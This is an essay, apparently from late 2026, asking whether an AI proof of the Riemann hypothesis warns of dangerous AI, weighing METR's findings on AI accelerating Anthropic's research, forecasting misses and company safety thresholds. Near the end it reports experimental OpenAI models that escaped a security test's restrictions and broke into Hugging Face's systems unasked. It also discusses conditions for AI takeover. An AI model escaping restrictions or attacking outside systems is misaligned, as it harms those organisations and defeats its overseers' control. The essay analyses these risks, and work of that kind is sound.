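AI has had mixed results in the fields nearest to mathematics. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports a series of major AI results in theoretical computer science, which relies on proofs as mathematics does. In physics, an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens trying to produce a realistic quantum theory of gravity and failed. That failure is weak evidence, because OpenAI's agents used more than 300 times as many tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem.

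Machine-learning research would be a harder test because its questions are less well defined. Suppose an AI agent wrote flawless code for a study, but specialists rejected the conclusion it drew from the results. The agent would pass a test that scored only its code, so the specialists' verdict would be better evidence of whether it could do research.

The best evidence on ordinary office work comes from *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, in which Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied their own employer, a company with an interest in the answer. As AI agents spread through the company, it produced more code per person, closed more sales per representative and processed more contracts. When the researchers followed the same employees over time, output rose as people adopted the new tools. Sales also depend on demand for the product, so the figures for code and contracts are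 probably better evidence.

These gains reach well beyond mathematics, but people still had to direct the agents and decide what to do with their work. By August, the agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even staff in non-technical jobs would have needed half their week to read everything their agents wrote. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention had become the bottleneck, and report that hiring managers had begun to care more about judgement and less about technical expertise.

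### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Good's argument depends mainly on whether AI can do AI research, and Anthropic has disclosed more about this than most companies. Its safety policy includes a threshold at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress. The company changed its view several times in 2026 on whether it had reached that threshold.

In February Anthropic published an assessment of the risks from automated research that relied partly on a survey of how employees used its models. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that the assessment didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the survey's sample was too small.

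In August Anthropic published a report saying that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less certain. METR read the private version and calculated from one of its indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast.

*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports Anthropic's September announcement that Claude was leading 26 per cent of its AI research and development. That figure is compatible with the work going less than twice as fast as before. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the pace would rise only by a factor of 1/0.74, or about 1.35. Any further gain would have to come from Claude helping people with the other 74 per cent.

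The most thorough outside measurement appeared on 5 November, after METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on thezvi, covers METR's main findings at length. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this.

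It is less certain how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and thinks other factors probably had a large influence in late 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give acceleration factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives a factor of 1.4.

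Employees reported far larger effects. Those using the most capable internal model estimated that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Self-reports tend to be unreliable, but even if the estimate is right, it could be consistent with a pace that has only doubled. By Amdahl's law, if some of the work becomes 12 times faster and the rest is unchanged, the overall pace doubles when the unchanged part made up about 45 per cent of the original time. That part could include waiting for experiments to finish, which skill at writing code will not shorten.

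The amount of code produced is no better as a measure. Anthropic merged eight times as much code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but its *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

On 10 November Anthropic told the American stock-market regulator that it had met its threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this on what it expected "from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The statements are consistent because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the direction of the company's research.

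METR's figure applies only to "well-specified tasks", the kind a benchmark can score. It is therefore good evidence for part of Yudkowsky's argument, that AI is getting better at improving AI where people can test the result. It is much weaker evidence about research whose value nobody can score. METR also found that most of the speed-up came from AI assisting people, although it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

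Whether this leads to an explosion depends on how strongly each improvement speeds up the next. Suppose A stands for the ability of AI and grows at the rate

dA/dt = Aᵏ

starting from A = 1. If k is 2, A becomes infinite at t = 1, as in the simple model of a fluid blowing up. If k is 1, A grows exponentially and exceeds 22,000 by t = 10. If k is 1/2, because each new improvement is harder to find, A reaches only 36 by then. AI speeds up its own progress in all three cases, and in all three the pace doubles at some point. One measurement of a doubled pace therefore can't show which kind of growth we are in.

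METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't examine the reasons for METR's view. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster.

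### What forecasters expected

Most forecasts of when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved were far too late. thezvi reports that in July 2026 users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s, and that shortly before the announcement they still expected it in 2035. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, told the Forecasting Research Institute that there was a 10 per cent chance of another Millennium problem being solved by the end of 2026. Claude did worse, estimating 0.05 per cent for a 40-day window and calling anything above 0.5 per cent "badly miscalibrated".

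Tao's record is more mixed. In December 2025 he told Live Science that within a few years AI would work through the literature and settle thousands of conjectures, a few of them high-profile (*AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*). He was right about the direction, though he may have underestimated the speed. But *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* (The New Indian Express) reports that in October he thought the Riemann hypothesis would need new kinds of both AI and mathematics.

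A few people instead expected progress too soon. In *A paradigm shift in mathematics*, Haggstrom recalls suggesting in March 2023 that AI might be able to write a passable doctoral thesis in mathematics within a couple of years. A computer scientist in the audience found this preposterous and held him to a two-year deadline, which passed without such a thesis. In May 2026, however, Timothy Gowers judged that a result GPT-5.5 Pro had produced in less than two hours was worthy of "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD".

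| Forecast | Made | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Haggstrom: AI might write a passable doctoral thesis in mathematics within a couple of years | March 2023 | Missed the deadline; work worth a thesis chapter by May 2026 |
| Daniel Litt, in a $200 bet at even odds: no proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026 | December 2024 | He lost with about six weeks to go |
| Sam Altman: systems that can find novel insights would probably arrive in 2026 | June 2025 | Correct, at least in mathematics |
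| Tao: AI would settle thousands of conjectures within a few years | December 2025 | Hundreds of results by October 2026 |
| Metaculus users: a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s | July 2026 | Proved four months later |
| Tao: a proof of the Riemann hypothesis perhaps in 2050 | October 2026 | Proved 35 days later |

The superforecasters' miss does not by itself show that they forecast badly, because an event with a 10 per cent chance should happen one time in ten. It is more worrying that forecasts about the pace of AI research were also too low. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up that research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic.

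People can easily overcorrect after a surprise. P versus NP, another Millennium problem, is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solution it can quickly check. Within about a week of the Riemann proof, the chance that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5 per cent to more than 50 on real-money prediction markets. Nothing in the proof bears directly on P versus NP, and thezvi considers the jump an overreaction, though he thought 5 per cent had been too low.

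The forecasting record shows that experts underestimated how soon AI would reach a goal they could state exactly, but it doesn't show that they underestimated how soon AI would become dangerous. Anyone who already expected a proof in 2026 learned little about either timeline when one arrived.

### Did anyone move the bar?

Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* describes how people have changed what they call intelligence as machines have improved. A century ago, most people would have included fast calculation and a good memory. After computers became far better than people at both, people started to use the word for what machines still couldn't do, such as conversation and recognising patterns. Machines can now do much of that too.

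People who revise a test after a machine passes it are sometimes protecting human pride, but they may also have learned that the test was bad. Checking what the critics said beforehand can help distinguish the two. About three years before AI had solved any Millennium problem, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Grant Sanderson, who runs the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad wouldn't simply be AGI. Sanderson answered that it would be one more benchmark. AI systems have since reached that standard, and in *Grant Sanderson*, Patel told him he had been right.

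Neither Sanderson nor Thomas Wolf changed his standard; Wolf had already said in March 2025 that elegant proofs wouldn't meet his. People who had expected an Olympiad gold to mean AGI had chosen a poor test. They had assumed that an AI able to solve those problems would also have the rest of human ability, as a gifted teenager would.

As a test of general superiority, proving the Riemann hypothesis has the same defect. It specifies a result but not how much help the AI may have or what else it must be able to do. A better test would have listed the other abilities in advance, such as running a laboratory or managing a project for a year, and counted the proof as a sign of general superiority only if AI acquired those abilities at about the same time.

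AI could be dangerous without being generally superior. Chimpanzees have better short-term memories than people, as Noahpinion points out, yet people took over the planet. Noahpinion expects that AI could do the same if it had permanent autonomy with long-term memory, highly capable robots and end-to-end control of AI production. This is speculation, but these three conditions are worth watching for, and proving a theorem doesn't provide any of them.

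### The milestone as an alarm

British miners began to carry canaries in the late nineteenth century to warn them of carbon monoxide. The birds made a good alarm because the gas that overcame them would also kill the miners, and it overcame the birds first. Similarly, an AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be a good warning of dangerous AI only if the proof depended on the abilities that make AI dangerous, and if an AI could produce it before those abilities became a threat.

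How much the proof should worry anyone depends largely on whether a narrow AI, one that is good only at mathematics, could also have found it. Suppose someone thought beforehand that there was a 20 per cent chance that dangerously general AI was close, and that such an AI would have a 60 per cent chance of proving the hypothesis by now. If a narrow AI had only a 5 per cent chance of proving it, the proof should raise that person's estimate that dangerously general AI is close from 20 to 75 per cent. If the narrow AI had a 40 per cent chance, the estimate should rise only to about 27 per cent. Yudkowsky and Granville could agree on every fact about the proof and still disagree about how alarming it is, because they would give different estimates of the narrow AI's chance of finding it.

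The alarm followed a security incident. In July 2026, four months before the proof, experimental OpenAI models escaped the restrictions on a security test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had told them to attack outside organisations. TechRadar's *An unreleased AI tackled a 150-year-old math problem* observes that nobody can prove, as they can prove a theorem, that a resourceful AI will respect every restriction. The incident was also direct evidence about whether AI is docile, the condition in Good's argument that a mathematical result can't test.

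The acceleration of AI research also came before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold ten days before Alpöge released the proof. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anyone who waited for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a warning would therefore have been at least ten days late, and perhaps four months late.

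An AI with one dangerous skill might never solve a famous problem. Many systems that protect bank and government data rely on the fact that computers can easily multiply two large primes but have no known way to recover them quickly from a product of some 600 digits. An AI that found a fast method could expose much of that data. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't help it much, since codebreakers can already assume the hypothesis is true.

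In The Algorithmic Bridge's *You Won't Have Access to the AI Frontier for Much Longer*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he has "specific information" that AI companies are holding back major, harmless breakthroughs in cryptography. He also takes seriously the unconfirmed rumours of dangerous ones. If those rumours are true, the companies have good reason to keep such discoveries secret, but they would want to announce a proof of a famous conjecture. Judging AI by this milestone therefore gives more weight to achievements the public would hear about anyway.

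A great discovery could come without any danger. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, which many had considered a pinnacle of human thought, but it could do nothing else. Its win shows that the fame of a task is a poor measure of how much its solution threatens anyone. The comparison can't show that the Riemann proof is equally harmless, because Claude is far more general than Deep Blue.

### What safety frameworks watch instead

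AI companies publish frameworks that set out which abilities would require stronger safeguards. The 2025 frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind concentrated on help with biological or chemical weapons, on cyberattacks and on the automation of AI research. None of them made a mathematical discovery a threshold.

OpenAI's version came closest to Good's argument. Its highest threshold for self-improvement was an AI that surpassed human research scientists, or one that produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and kept up that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's framework included AI that substantially accelerates AI progress beyond its historical rate. A great proof might have prompted either company to test a model more closely, but the proof alone would not have met these thresholds.

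Such thresholds are a better guide to the danger than a theorem is, and companies can test for several of them separately. Anthropic, for example, built an automated system to find ways around the safeguards that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. It then compared the system's findings with what outside testers had found over about five months (Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*).

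A threshold can also come with an agreed response, as when miners left the pit if a canary collapsed. Nobody had agreed beforehand what to do if an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* reports that in the days after the proof, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft warned that the industry was "crossing a threshold", and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for an industry-wide cap on AI development.

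Anthropic bars any newly trained model that advances the frontier from helping to develop future models for 14 days, except in safety work, so that people can study it first. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, proposes principles for AI legislation. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. He thinks AI cannot yet build its successor without people, but may be able to in the near future. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, objected that the plan gives regulators a kill switch with no safeguard against misuse.

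The proof is easier for the public to verify than these thresholds. Anyone with a suitable computer could check it, and dozens of people did so within a day. But to decide whether AI has doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, the public has to rely on the company's own judgement and on a METR report from which the company removed most of the best evidence.
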